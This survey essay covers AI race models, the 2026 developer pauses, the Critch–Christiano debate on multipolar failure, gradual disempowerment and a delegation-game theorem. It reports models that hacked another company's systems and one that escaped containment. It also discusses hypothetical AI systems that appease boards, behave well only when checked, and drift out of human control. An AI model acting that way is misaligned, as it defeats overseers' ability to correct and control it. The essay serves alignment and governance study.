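When the teams know everything, the leader takes as much care as it can without giving the other team a reason to overtake it. Suppose the capabilities are 0.8 and 0.6 and enmity is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, for a score of 0.4. To beat that, the weaker team would have to drop its safety just below 0.2, which would make winning worth slightly less than 0.2. If it lets the leader win, it has a 40% chance of an outcome it values at 0.5, which is worth 0.2, so it has no reason to cut further.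 If the leader took more care, the weaker team would gain by overtaking it. A leader with a narrow lead can therefore take very little care before the other team gains by overtaking it.

The model explains why careful teams would cut corners, but it doesn't show that they are blameless. Each team knowingly accepts a large risk of disaster, and whether that is reckless depends on how much caution others can fairly demand of a team under such pressure.

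### What changes when rivals can respond

In the 2013 model, each team chooses its safety level once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms instead watch each other and can change how fast they develop AI at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety improves steadily, but more slowly than the AI of a firm at full speed. Whenever the more advanced firm's AI is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Until a disaster happens, a firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does.

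Suppose two firms' profits grow by 4% a year when both race, and safety advances half as fast as the firms do. If both slowed to the pace of safety, their profits would grow by 2% a year with no risk of disaster. Racing is then worse for both if it brings a constant risk of disaster above 2% a year. Each firm may still be tempted to pull ahead, because part of the leader's profit comes at the other's expense.

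Fudenberg and Koh found that whether firms race depends on how dangerous it is to advance faster than safety does. When the danger is low, the firms race. When it is high, racing can no longer be an equilibrium, and the firms can hold each other back without government help. In between, either racing or restraint can be an equilibrium, so firms that expect each other to race may do so even though both would prefer to slow down. Faster progress in safety makes restraint more likely, but it doesn't rule out a race, even when safety advances almost as fast as a sprinting firm.

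The firms in the model show restraint only because a disaster would end their profits. Restraint would be easier if they also counted the damage to everyone else.

Information also has a different effect in the 2026 model, because a firm that sees its rival hold back can hold back too, whereas a team in the 2013 model can use what it learns about its rival only to decide how many corners to cut. Restraint becomes harder if firms can hide new capabilities for a while before releasing them, since a firm can then build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. AI developers release new systems often and watch each other closely, so the 2026 model seems closer to their situation. But it has only two firms, and it treats the speed of safety research as fixed, when in practice competition may draw money and staff away from that research.

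Researchers disagree about how much a shared catastrophe deters states. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either pause or race towards superintelligence, with racing carrying a 15% risk of catastrophe. In the model, a state can lose more from a catastrophe than it would gain by winning safely. If both states consider catastrophe bad enough, each does best to pause whatever the other does. If they fear it less, both may prefer a joint pause but not trust each other to keep to it, or the leader may pause while the weaker state tries to catch up. When the states are evenly matched and fear losing more than catastrophe, they race.

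By contrast, in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), even an enormous catastrophe does not deter the rivals, because it would hit both of them and so cancels out of their calculations. The disagreement seems to depend on whether one side's restraint makes the catastrophe less likely. A state gains little safety by waiting if its rival will go ahead regardless, but a lot if the rival would wait too.

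### What AI developers did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might become less safe. This reasoning matches the incentive account. A company that simply wanted to keep making money would give the same reason, though competition would be part of the explanation in that case too.

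OpenAI's decision to pause some of its training in August fits less well. Its models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test, and it had early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might be critically good at hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on the latest models the company meant to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold after that. The company reported "great cost and delays" to its research from the new security work and estimated that monitoring its models took about 20% as much computing power as running them.

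According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety, although its own policy committed it to pausing at this level of risk. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced the pause days after Anthropic had said its own safeguards made one unnecessary. This suggests that competition does not always stop a company from slowing down alone.

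OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model got out of a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. This time it suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company would abandon the affected training run and start a new one. The pause lasted until 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November.

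Other developers also made sacrifices. In early September, Anthropic said it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work. In October, the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing material on cyberattacks from its training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up only part of a large improvement.

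None of this shows that competition was weak. The pauses lasted only weeks, and Axios wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither is stopping". Some incentives also favoured caution. Both companies were preparing to go public, and Nolan described them as competing to look careful about safety without slowing so much that they lost customers. Andrew Freedman, who runs an AI safety nonprofit, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers if it hadn't paused.

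If this defence is right that a company follows its incentives whether it races or pauses, the incentive account predicts nothing unless its proponents say beforehand which pressures will win. Fudenberg and Koh's model comes closer to making a prediction possible, because in it firms race while the danger is low and hold back when it is high. The pauses of 2026 did follow alarming incidents, but they also fit the simpler explanation that managers were frightened by what their models had done and behaved responsibly.

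The companies' political requests are better evidence that they felt constrained. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism for slowing AI development if necessary, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) promised that OpenAI would slow or stop when safety required it. He also said that technical work inside individual labs would not be enough, and called for mandatory rules and shared standards on when to slow down.

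A company that is willing to slow down if its rivals do has good reason to want a rule that binds them all. As Fudenberg and Koh note, critics suspect a different motive and warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms.

### Do races differ between industries?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that races to the bottom on safety are an old problem with well-understood remedies. American clothing factories, meatpackers, steamboat operators, mines and airlines all went through them. Customers and workers couldn't easily judge how safe products and workplaces were, so companies saved money on safety and left others to suffer the harm. The races ended once regulation made companies pay for poor safety through inspections, liability or labelling.

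Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will follow the same pattern, with large differences between sectors. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo, which deployed its cars cautiously, did best and came to lead in safety. Its more aggressive competitor Cruise lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was known for a lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety helped cause these outcomes, though four companies (these three and Tesla) are too few to show that on their own.

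In social media, by contrast, TikTok's success put pressure on its competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the outcomes differed partly because blame is harder to assign in social media. After a car crash, people can usually find out whether the car failed, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once, whereas researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms do. If this explanation is right, competition should do the most damage where nobody can trace a harm to its source, which is also where it is hardest to tell whether anyone was at fault.

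Zwetsloot and Dafoe use Uber as an example of competition leading engineers to switch off a brake, while Narayanan and Kapoor use it as an example of the market punishing a company that neglected safety. Both can be true, but the punishment came after a pedestrian had died. Although this kind of correction works for harms that a society can survive and learn from, it is much less reassuring about a disaster that would end the competition for everyone.

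Narayanan and Kapoor also think countries have less reason to race, because a country that adopts AI carelessly will suffer most of the accidents itself. They compare this with nuclear power, where countries never raced as they did over nuclear weapons. They exclude military AI from their analysis, so their argument doesn't cover the submarine example. They also worry less about how companies develop AI than about how people use it. The 2026 incidents make that harder to accept, since OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test, before any customer was involved.

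### What the incentive account predicts

One could test the incentive account by comparing two groups of furniture makers with identical buying agents. Their staff see the same screens, have the same training and can stop the agents in the same way. In one group, each firm has a long-term contract with its own sawmill, while in the other, all the firms bid for the same timber every morning. If the incentive account is right, the firms that bid against each other should do more damage, for instance by panic buying.

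The damage should grow as the firms become more evenly matched, as more of them bid, and as the reward for ordering first increases. It should shrink if each firm has to pay for the trouble it causes others, even if nobody changes the agents or how staff supervise them. The delegation account gives no reason to expect this reduction.

If competition causes the harm, replacing the people involved should not prevent it either. Suppose a head of purchasing removes the hour's delay from her firm's agent, the agent helps start a panic, and the firm dismisses her. Her successor has the same sales targets and the same rivals, so he will presumably remove the delay too. If he keeps it and the firm does well, her judgement contributed more to the harm than the market did.

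The self-driving companies don't fit this prediction well. Waymo and Uber were competing for much the same market, yet Waymo was far more careful. People and company cultures evidently made a difference. Waymo also came out ahead, which counts against one possible defense of the incentive account, that competition drives out careful firms until only careless ones are left. That may still happen in some industries.

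The account's predictions about openness depend on the model. In the 2013 race model, teams become more dangerous when they learn how capable they are, while in Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden progress makes restraint harder. An experiment in which openness reduced harm would therefore support Fudenberg and Koh's model over the 2013 one, but it would not show whether incentives matter more than delegation.

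Evidence from real markets may not show whether delegation or incentives explains the harm. Firms under competitive pressure may give their agents bigger budgets and spend less time checking orders, so if competitive markets have more AI accidents, either explanation could be right. Researchers can separate the two more easily in an experiment that gives the same AI models the same tasks and changes only whether they compete.

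## Would AI systems that serve their owners prevent these harms?

One way to compare the two accounts is to imagine that engineers have solved the simplest problem of delegation, so that every AI system does what its own principal wants. If harms that are nobody's fault then mostly stopped, bad delegation would have been their main cause. If they continued much as before, competition would explain them better. Several AI researchers argued about this in 2021 in the comments on a post by Critch, who had written ARCHES with Krueger the year before.

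In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) described several ways humanity could die out because of AI without any one person, company or machine being mainly responsible. Much of the argument about these stories also applies to smaller harms.

### The Production Web

Critch calls a process robust and agent-agnostic if it tends towards the same result whichever actors carry out its steps. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one of them, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because whoever is at the front chooses the route, and that may be different people at different times. Someone who wanted to keep one person away from the restaurant might find it easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere.

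Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised Critch on the idea and commented as tkgilbert, wrote that roles such as producer and consumer explain these processes better than particular actors do. To understand why a market fails, he would check whether it has monopolies, unions or captured regulators before considering what any one firm might do.

Critch's main story, the Production Web, begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language skills with planning. Competing software firms use it to build assistants for managers, and the assistants soon replace most of the managers. Companies that don't automate fall behind. The most automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities trade with each other faster and faster, until together they need nothing from anyone else. They stop using ordinary money because human-run banks are too slow, and this leaves auditors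 without a paper trail.

People get cheap goods throughout, so it is hard to prove in court that the companies are doing harm. Even the companies' own boards can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies and can no longer stop them. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which humans need and machines don't.

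Critch then changed the details. In a second version, AI replaces engineers before managers. In a third, banks automate to keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports. But some countries relax their rules to attract the new companies, and stricter countries have to follow or fall behind. A fourth version takes a couple of years at most. Its companies are programs that hold money and make deals on their own, and they cover the Earth with factories that build more factories.

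All four versions involve the same pressure to produce more, faster and more cheaply. Critch compares this pressure to a control loop, like a thermostat that brings a room back to the same temperature whoever opens the window. The pressure rewards any step that speeds up production, so the outcome doesn't depend on which job AI takes over first or whether banks adapt. Aligning or shutting down one company's AI system would not stop the process, because another company would take its place. This argument applies the counterfactual test for structural risk and explains its result.

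But Critch chose the ending of every version, so the stories illustrate this kind of robustness but don't show that real economies have it. One reviewer, who recommends the post to everyone they mentor, objected that Critch assumes much of the economy always makes the most efficient change. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may object to automation. Regulators also have to fail in every version, but regulation eventually ended the races to the bottom in American mines and airlines.

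Critch thought his explanation was compatible with one based on individual actors. He compared the two to chemistry and biology, which describe the same body in different ways. The explanation based on individual actors suggests giving every AI system strong preferences against pushing humans aside, while his suggests reducing competitive pressure. He thought both remedies were valuable and arguably necessary.

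### Why would a loyal company ruin its shareholders?

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, didn't see why the stories called for anything beyond ordinary alignment work. The management assistants and automated companies in them don't serve the goals of their users and owners, so the failures seemed familiar to her, with one system failing one user or owner. She accepted that AI systems loyal to different people could still leave all of those people worse off, as when fishing crews empty a shared lake. Critch replied that this was what he meant, but Kosoy thought the stories described something else.

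Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training AI models on human feedback, pressed the same objection in more detail. He argued that a company that served its shareholders would also automate, trade quickly and invest heavily, but would eventually use the proceeds for their benefit. He asked Critch at what point it would stop doing so. If food and oxygen were running out, a loyal company should work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories. He also asked why a loyal AI chief executive that could see disaster coming wouldn't explain this to the board.

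The stories give this objection some support. Critch wrote that the companies' true objectives lie in large, opaque networks of parameters trained to produce good business results. Christiano took this as directly stating that the companies were misaligned. Critch said he would have called them "imperfectly aligned", but accepted "misaligned". The fastest version also includes actions that few shareholders would have asked for, such as sending armed drones to encourage national leaders to give up their nuclear weapons.

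Another commenter questioned whether companies aim to benefit their shareholders even today. A company usually tries to raise its share price, which is a different goal. It could do that by polluting a river its own shareholders drink from, if each of them also held shares in several other polluters and no single company could make the water safe by stopping. An AI system that pursued the share price perfectly would then harm its owners. This weakens Christiano's objection, though he could reply that a system serving its owners well would at least tell them about the pollution.

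Carl Shulman, who helped create the 2013 race model, made a similar argument about governments. By his figures, a few powers (the United States with its NATO allies and Japan, and China) account for about two-fifths of the world's economy and an even larger share of the AI industry. They regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and they have so far avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons. Honest and very capable AI advisers would warn them if an unregulated race was about to kill everyone, including their leaders. These powers are few enough to bargain with each other, and rich enough to give up a lot and still stay ahead of everyone else.

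Shulman expected reasonably good alignment between each system and its user to remove most of the danger. He allowed for an exception if AI let tiny firms or countries match the great powers before anyone could stop them. He also thought the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with good advice, though he considered this unlikely. He saw competition as the main reason people would leave badly aligned systems in charge long enough to cause a catastrophe.

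Critch was less confident that governments would act. He estimated at least a 10% chance that, this century, two or more cultures would each gradually give up control over their technology until humanity died out against its will. He put the chance of a single power taking over the world at about 3% at most. These were personal estimates, and he offered no calculation for them.

### How a board could give up control

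Critch replied to Christiano that a loyal chief executive might not meet the board often enough to have such a conversation. Suppose a board puts an AI system in charge of its company, and the system serves it well. At first they hold regular meetings, which Critch called "alignment check-ins", so that the board can check the system's decisions and correct its course. But the meetings take time, and the company starts to look slow beside rivals that hold fewer of them.

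The board therefore tells the system to do more without asking. Even if the system warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, the board tells it to go ahead. Other boards do the same, and each wishes the others would stop, but they reach no agreement. Critch points to antitrust law, which restricts what competitors may agree on, as one obstacle.

Over time, the companies' AI systems get better at making deals over simple goals, such as producing more, than over complicated ones, such as protecting what people value. Each company moves a little further from what its board wanted. Every board has approved this in its own company but wishes the others would not allow it in theirs.

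The furniture makers face the same problem when each drops a sensible delay because its rivals have none. Their systems follow every instruction, but the boards give instructions they would rather not give. Critch concluded that an additional researcher worried about extinction would do more good by studying how companies and countries can bargain than by making alignment easier. Technology companies already want their systems to do what they are told, while few researchers worried about extinction were working on such agreements.

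He also thought that Christiano was treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks, when it is a matter of degree. Small shortfalls can add up, just as 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero, while 1 stays at 1. A system with a 99.99% chance of getting each decision right would make about a hundred mistakes in a million decisions. How much that matters depends on whether anyone corrects the mistakes and whether they push in the same direction. A hundred bad timber orders in a million would hardly trouble a furniture maker, but a hundred decisions that each slightly weakened its board's control might do serious harm.

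Christiano was willing to treat misalignment as a matter of degree, but he did not accept that Critch's chief executive was only slightly misaligned. He called a system that satisfies the board on each decision while moving further from what the board really wants "a paradigm example of being misaligned". He said the same of a system that behaves well only when someone can check. He would expect this outcome if researchers made no progress on alignment and companies put existing systems in charge. He considered preventing it the central purpose of alignment research.

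Another commenter suggested that the two men were imagining different check-ins. If a small team could correct the system in a couple of days, it was probably close to what the board wanted all along. If correcting it took a large part of the effort that had gone into training it, the system was badly misaligned from the start, and the meetings had been hiding this. On this reading, Critch's scenario needs check-ins that require little enough effort for the system to count as loyal but are slow enough for competition to eliminate them. That is possible in a market where hours matter, but less plausible for decisions that take months.

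Rohin Shah thought that both failures contributed a great deal to the story, which would no longer seem plausible if AI systems did what their users intended or if people coordinated much better. Critch agreed. Shah guessed that technical researchers could do somewhat more good by working on alignment than on coordination, but he thought it mattered more which topic interested them. Both accounts can therefore be right about the same disaster, and Critch and Christiano partly disagree about which cause is easier to remove.

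### How fast does competition remove careful actors?

Critch's scenario also requires careful companies to lose out quickly. Christiano thought they would lose ground very slowly. In his example, people on average save and reinvest 99% of their income, while one person saves 95% and spends the rest on things she values. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, he wrote, her share of the world will have fallen by about half.

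He did not explain how he got this figure, and a simple calculation gives a smaller loss. If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, hers grows 95/99 times as fast as the average. When the economy has grown by a factor of 10,000, her wealth has grown by a factor of 10,000^(95/99), or about 6,900, so her share is about 69% of what it was. The economy would have to grow about 28 million-fold before her share fell by half.

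This supports Christiano's point more strongly than his own figure does. The careful person spends 5% of her income on things other than growth, five times the average, and still keeps more than two-thirds of her share. She also becomes thousands of times richer. Growing that much would take more than 300 years at 3% a year, or about 35 years at 30%.

But the example assumes that her spending doesn't make her investments less profitable. Check-ins may cost little money, but they may also slow down every deal and therefore the growth of the whole company. The same formula shows how much the size of this slowdown matters.

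| Careful company's growth rate, compared with the average | Its share after 10,000-fold growth, compared with the start | Growth in its own wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 0.69 | 6,900-fold |
| 90% | 0.40 | 4,000-fold |
| 75% | 0.10 | 1,000-fold |
| 50% | 0.01 | 100-fold |

A company that grows half as fast as the average ends up with little influence, even though it is a hundred times bigger than before. In some markets it would not survive. If every customer buys from the fastest seller, a company can lose all its customers because of a small delay, much as the team with the highest score wins everything in the 2013 race model.

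The example also assumes that people keep what they own, as Christiano recognised. He thought taxes and war normally move much more wealth than differences in saving do, and that competition would most obviously do harm through war or a race to claim resources in space. The example leaves out externalities as well, and these matter more for the Production Web. Someone who keeps 69% of her share of the world's wealth still can't breathe if other people's factories have used up the oxygen.

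Critch agreed that supporting humans would be a very small burden in the long run, but he worried about the early years, when a small advantage might decide who set the terms. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. Inside one of them, a business subculture develops that cares only about efficiency. The change is too gradual to prompt leaders on either side to meet about it. That culture pulls ahead, and the other feels threatened and lets a similar subculture develop.

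Christiano asked why the efficient subculture would pull ahead, since people who care about human welfare can also invest to gain influence later. Critch answered that they could often gain influence most easily by investing in the efficient companies or copying them. Those companies would also share a simple goal, and groups with a common goal find it easier to work together. He took this last idea from Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk.

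Christiano wanted a concrete example of such cooperation and could not think of one himself. He considered American and Chinese companies that make widgets. If an American company gave its discoveries to Chinese competitors for free, it would lose out to American companies that sold theirs, and selling them would also benefit the United States most. Critch replied that two automated monopolies might still agree to charge each other less if both gained. But loyal companies could make that deal too, so it doesn't explain why disloyal ones would win.

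By this point, the disagreement had narrowed to how much a competitor loses by keeping its AI systems working for people. Christiano thought the loss would be "extremely low" unless it was hard to align a system with a single user. Critch expected it to be high, because rivals would find it difficult to agree on keeping their safeguards. If Christiano is right, a careful board can keep its check-ins with little disadvantage, whereas Critch's view implies that it can keep them only if its rivals do too.

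### Loyal systems that start a war

Some harms could happen even if owners gave up nothing to make their AI systems loyal. In Critch's original "Flash War", two countries use AI to monitor each other's weapons, and each threatens all-out retaliation if it detects an attack. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. In one version the machines retaliate automatically, and in another humans read a false warning and follow their orders to retaliate. Critch accepted that more reliable detectors would help, but pointed out that the disaster also depends on each country using threats to deter the other.

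In *All of JesseClifton's Comments + Replies*, Jesse Clifton, who studies conflict between AI systems, changes how the countries come to make such threats. In his version, leaders hand military decisions to AI systems that they wrongly believe to be excellent strategists. The systems' goals mostly match their leaders' goals. They recommend committing in advance to instant retaliation, and sincerely tell the leaders that this is the best policy and won't end in catastrophe. Then a malfunction triggers the commitments, as in Critch's story. The war moves too fast for the leaders to intervene, or they decide that their systems are still the best commanders available. Each side does what it thinks is best for its own people until nobody can recover.

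Shulman found it hard to believe that leaders would irreversibly hand over so much to systems so bad at the job. An AI system powerful enough to run a nuclear arsenal should also be able to forecast the risk of war. Bargaining between such systems might still break down and destroy both sides, but the systems would have given their leaders realistic odds of this, so on average it shouldn't come as a surprise.

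Clifton was less sure. Leaders who see a system perform well in many fields may assume it is good at this one too, and competition gives them a reason to deploy it before checking. Armies have trusted overconfident bureaucracies before. He added that if leaders could judge such systems accurately, it might be because researchers had already done a lot of work on cooperation between AI systems, building realistic simulations and tools for seeing how one system reasons about another. In that case, Kosoy and Christiano could not credit the leaders' good judgement to alignment alone.

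Shulman's argument is most convincing for tasks where people can check many forecasts against what happened. A furniture maker finds out every week whether its agent predicted demand correctly. Leaders have no such record for nuclear war, and a system could be right about a thousand smaller crises and still be wrong about one that could turn nuclear. In the delegation account's terms, instruction works in Clifton's case but comprehension fails, because the leaders don't know what their systems are bad at. The rivalry between the countries gives them a reason to use the systems before they find out.

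### People who own nothing the AI systems serve

Christiano's objection is about shareholders, but a company can serve its shareholders faithfully while doing nothing for anyone else. In the 2021 exchange, Critch said that many people already feel their employers use them in ways that have little to do with their own values. Christiano answered that this was a common and important complaint about who gains from the economy, but that it was different from claiming that companies would fail their own shareholders.

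*Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Krueger and others, made this wider group central to the argument. It starts from the idea that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems can do this work, institutions have less reason to look after humans, and formal means of control, such as voting and consumer choice, may weaken as well. A government funded by oil revenue already depends less on its taxpayers.

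Losing influence in one area can cause people to lose it in others. Companies that earn most of their money through AI could use it to influence politics and the media, and the resulting laws and attitudes could make it easier to replace more people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence this way, without a sudden takeover. Critch's Production Web depends on companies drifting away from their owners, but here the owners might get what they want for a long time while everyone else loses the ability to object.

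Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, raised a version of the 2021 objection in the comments on the paper, citing Kosoy and Christiano. He doubted that this would happen if developers could align each AI system with its designers' intentions at little extra cost. He was more worried that some people would use AI to seize power over others.

Greenblatt's reply works best for people who still have power when their AI advisers warn them. Voters with honest advisers could notice that their influence was shrinking and demand a share in the new wealth while governments still needed their support. The reply works less well for people who have already lost their influence. An AI adviser might correctly tell a worker that her employer no longer needs her, but that wouldn't give her any bargaining power.

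It therefore matters whom AI systems obey, as well as how faithfully. The post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* predicts that the first AI systems with human-like general abilities will probably take orders from whoever runs the projects that build them, because obedience seems easier to build in than good values and people in charge tend to like power. If those people used the systems to take over a country, it would be obvious who was to blame. In gradual disempowerment, nobody does anything so blatant. *Machines of Faithful Obedience* also assumes that training can make AI systems faithful and obedient, but it does not take a good outcome for granted.

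In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith takes a middle position. He accepts that solving alignment, as he defines it, isn't "enough on its own" where competition continues. But he says it would give people safe help from AI systems far more capable than themselves, and they could use that help to deal with the competition. Similarly, Kosoy suggested in 2021 that people could ask their loyal AI systems to design systems that cooperate better, and that the loyal systems would have a reason to become more cooperative themselves if they thought their rivals might do the same.

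This help may come too late for the decisions that matter most. Shulman, who was sceptical of technical research on cooperation between AI systems for much the same reason as Kosoy, thought the more important coordination problems would arise earlier, between humans still developing the technology. At that stage, companies would be deciding how much testing to skip, and they would not yet have help from the highly capable AI advisers that the testing was meant to make safe.

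Critch's estimates later became much more pessimistic. In comments collected in *All of Andrew_Critch's Comments + Replies*, he gave a 35% probability to extinction through a loss of control over AI. He gave another 50% to what he calls industrial dehumanization, in which humans die out as industry stops serving them, without such a loss of control. He also wrote that nobody can tell whether technical safety research will help people unless they have a model of how companies and governments will use it.

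He now attributes industrial dehumanization to "successionism", the belief that AI should replace humanity or that it would be acceptable if it did. This makes industrial dehumanization a less clear example of a harm that is nobody's fault, because people who want machines to replace humanity, and who build an economy that does so, intend the result.

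## Can the harm be divided between the two causes?

Critch and Christiano disagreed about how much of an imagined disaster came from AI systems that failed their owners and how much came from competition between the owners. Settling this for a real harm would require measuring the two contributions separately. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) showed how to do something close to this in a simplified setting. They distinguish control failures, in which an AI agent doesn't do what its own principal wants, from cooperation failures, in which agents that each serve their principals still produce a poor result together.

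### One situation, two games

In mathematics, a game is a set of players, the choices open to each, and the payoff each gets from every combination of choices. A delegation game combines two games that share the same choices. The payoffs in the agents' game represent what the AI agents are trying to achieve, while those in the principals' game represent what the same choices are worth to the principals, the people the agents act for. Each principal has one agent and leaves every decision to it.

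In Sourbut and colleagues' example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway (route A) and a beachfront road (route B). The motorway is worth 6 to a car and the beachfront is worth 2. If both cars choose the same road, congestion reduces that value by 3 for each car on the motorway or by 2 on the beachfront. The passengers may value the journeys differently.

| Routes of the first and second car | Cars' payoffs | Passengers' payoffs in the original example |
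|---|---|---|
| A and A | 3 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| A and B | 6 and 2 | 3 and 3 |
| B and A | 2 and 6 | 4 and 6 |
| B and B | 0 and 0 | 3 and 0 |

Suppose first that the passengers have exactly the same preferences as their cars, so that the middle column applies to them too. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does. It gets 3 instead of 2 if the other car also takes the motorway, and 6 instead of 0 if the other takes the beachfront. Both cars therefore take the motorway, and each passenger gets 3. If one car took the beachfront instead, the passengers would average 4, and by taking turns the cars could give each passenger that average over many trips. Both cars act exactly on their passengers' preferences, so the whole loss is a cooperation failure.

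Now consider the passengers in the right-hand column, the first of whom likes the beachfront. Both cars still choose the motorway, and the passengers average 2.5. They would have averaged 5 if the first car had taken the beachfront. Loyalty alone would achieve this, because a car that served the first passenger could never do worse by taking the beachfront, and a car that served the second could never do worse by taking the motorway.

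The same traffic jam, with the same two cars, is therefore a cooperation failure for one pair of passengers and a control failure for the other. Someone watching only the cars couldn't tell which it was.

### Four measures

Control and cooperation can each fail because the players want different things or because they are not competent enough to get what they want. Sourbut and colleagues therefore use four measures, each of which runs from 0 to 1:

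- **Individual alignment** is how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are exact opposites. To calculate it, the researchers put both sets of payoffs on a common scale and measure the distance between them.
- **Individual capability** is how well an agent pursues its own aims, given what the others do. An agent that gets 90% of the way from its worst available payoff to its best scores 0.9.
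- **Collective alignment** is how far the agents want the same outcomes as each other. The researchers compare each agent with an imaginary one that cares only about the group's total, and give more weight to agents with stronger preferences.
- **Collective capability** is how well the agents avoid the losses that come from each looking after itself. They might do this through communication, promises, shared norms or institutions, and the measure is the same whichever they use.

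In the original example, the first car's individual alignment is 1/3, the second car's is 5/6, and their collective alignment is 1/3. The capabilities depend on how the cars behave, so the payoffs don't determine them.

### Loyal agents and a nearly total loss

Sourbut and colleagues prove that people can lose almost everything even when they have perfect control over their agents. Suppose two furniture makers each have a loyal and fully competent buying agent. If both agents wait for the normal timber price, each firm gets 0.99. If only one orders early, its firm gets 1 and the other gets 0. If both order early, each firm gets 0.01. An agent that orders early always gets its firm slightly more, whatever the other agent does, so both order early and each firm ends up with 0.98 less than if both had waited.

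This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, like the game that Jervis plays with his students. The gap can be almost as wide as the whole range between the principals' ideal and worst payoffs. For any number x above zero, there is a game with perfect individual alignment, perfect individual capability and only one equilibrium, in which the principals lose a fraction 1 − x of that range. Loyal AI systems therefore can't guarantee a good outcome, as Critch had argued, but the proof doesn't show how common such games are.

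Agents can also do badly when they want almost the same thing. In the best-known version of the traveller's dilemma, two travellers each name a price between 2 and 100. Both receive the lower price, except that whoever named it gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less. Both would like the prices to be high, but each can gain by naming a price one below the other's, and the only equilibrium is for both to name 2. Sourbut and colleagues use a game of this kind to show that the loss can be nearly total even when collective alignment is nearly perfect.

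Small mistakes can be just as harmful. Suppose two agents would each get a payoff of 1 if both moved to a new trading platform, but get almost nothing on the old one. The first to move gains only a tiny amount until the other follows. Flawless agents would notice this gain and both end up on the new platform, but agents that overlook tiny gains could stay on the old one indefinitely.

### What the theorem adds up

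The main theorem puts an upper limit on the principals' loss. With some of the symbols simplified, it is:

L ≤ (4K/n) Σ sᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r[(w₀ − wₑ) + (1 − CC)(wₘ − w₀)] + R

L is the difference between the best average payoff the principals could have had and the one they got. The first term on the right accounts for disloyalty. For each of the n principals, it multiplies the agent's shortfall in individual alignment (1 − IAᵢ) by how much the principal has at stake (sᵢ). K is a constant that depends on how the distance between preferences is measured.

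The part in square brackets is measured in the agents' own payoffs, and r converts it into the principals' payoffs. The agents' average payoff is w₀ in the worst equilibrium they could reach without mistakes, and wₑ in the worst they could reach with the mistakes their individual capabilities allow. The difference between the two is the most they could lose through incompetence. The best average the agents could reach is wₘ, so wₘ − w₀ is the most that competent agents could lose by each looking after themselves. Better collective capability (CC) reduces this loss.

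The division needs a remainder, R, because agents may give some principals too much or too little weight. An agent that scores its principal's gains out of 1,000 counts for more in the group's total than one that scores them out of 10, even if both principals care equally. Loyal and capable agents will then reach an outcome that can't be improved for anyone without making someone else worse off, but it might not have the highest total for the principals. R disappears if every agent's scores convert to its principal's gains at the same rate, or if all the agents have the same goal.

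In words, the total loss is at most the sum of the losses that disloyalty, incompetence and poor cooperation could cause, plus the remainder, R. For the two loyal cars, the first term and R are both 0. The cars make no mistakes, so w₀ and wₑ are both 3. They don't cooperate at all, so CC is 0, and the best average is 4. The limit is therefore 4 − 3 = 1, which is exactly what the passengers lose.

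Suppose the first car misjudges the traffic and takes the beachfront. Its passenger gets 2 instead of 3, but the other passenger gets 6, and the average rises from 3 to 4. A control failure has cancelled out a cooperation failure. If someone repaired the car and changed nothing else, the average would drop back to 3.

Occasional mistakes by both cars would also help. If each car independently took the wrong road on one trip in five, the average would be 3.2, still better than with two faultless cars. Mistakes would do harm overall only if each car made them on more than two trips in five, because the cars would then meet on the beachfront too often.

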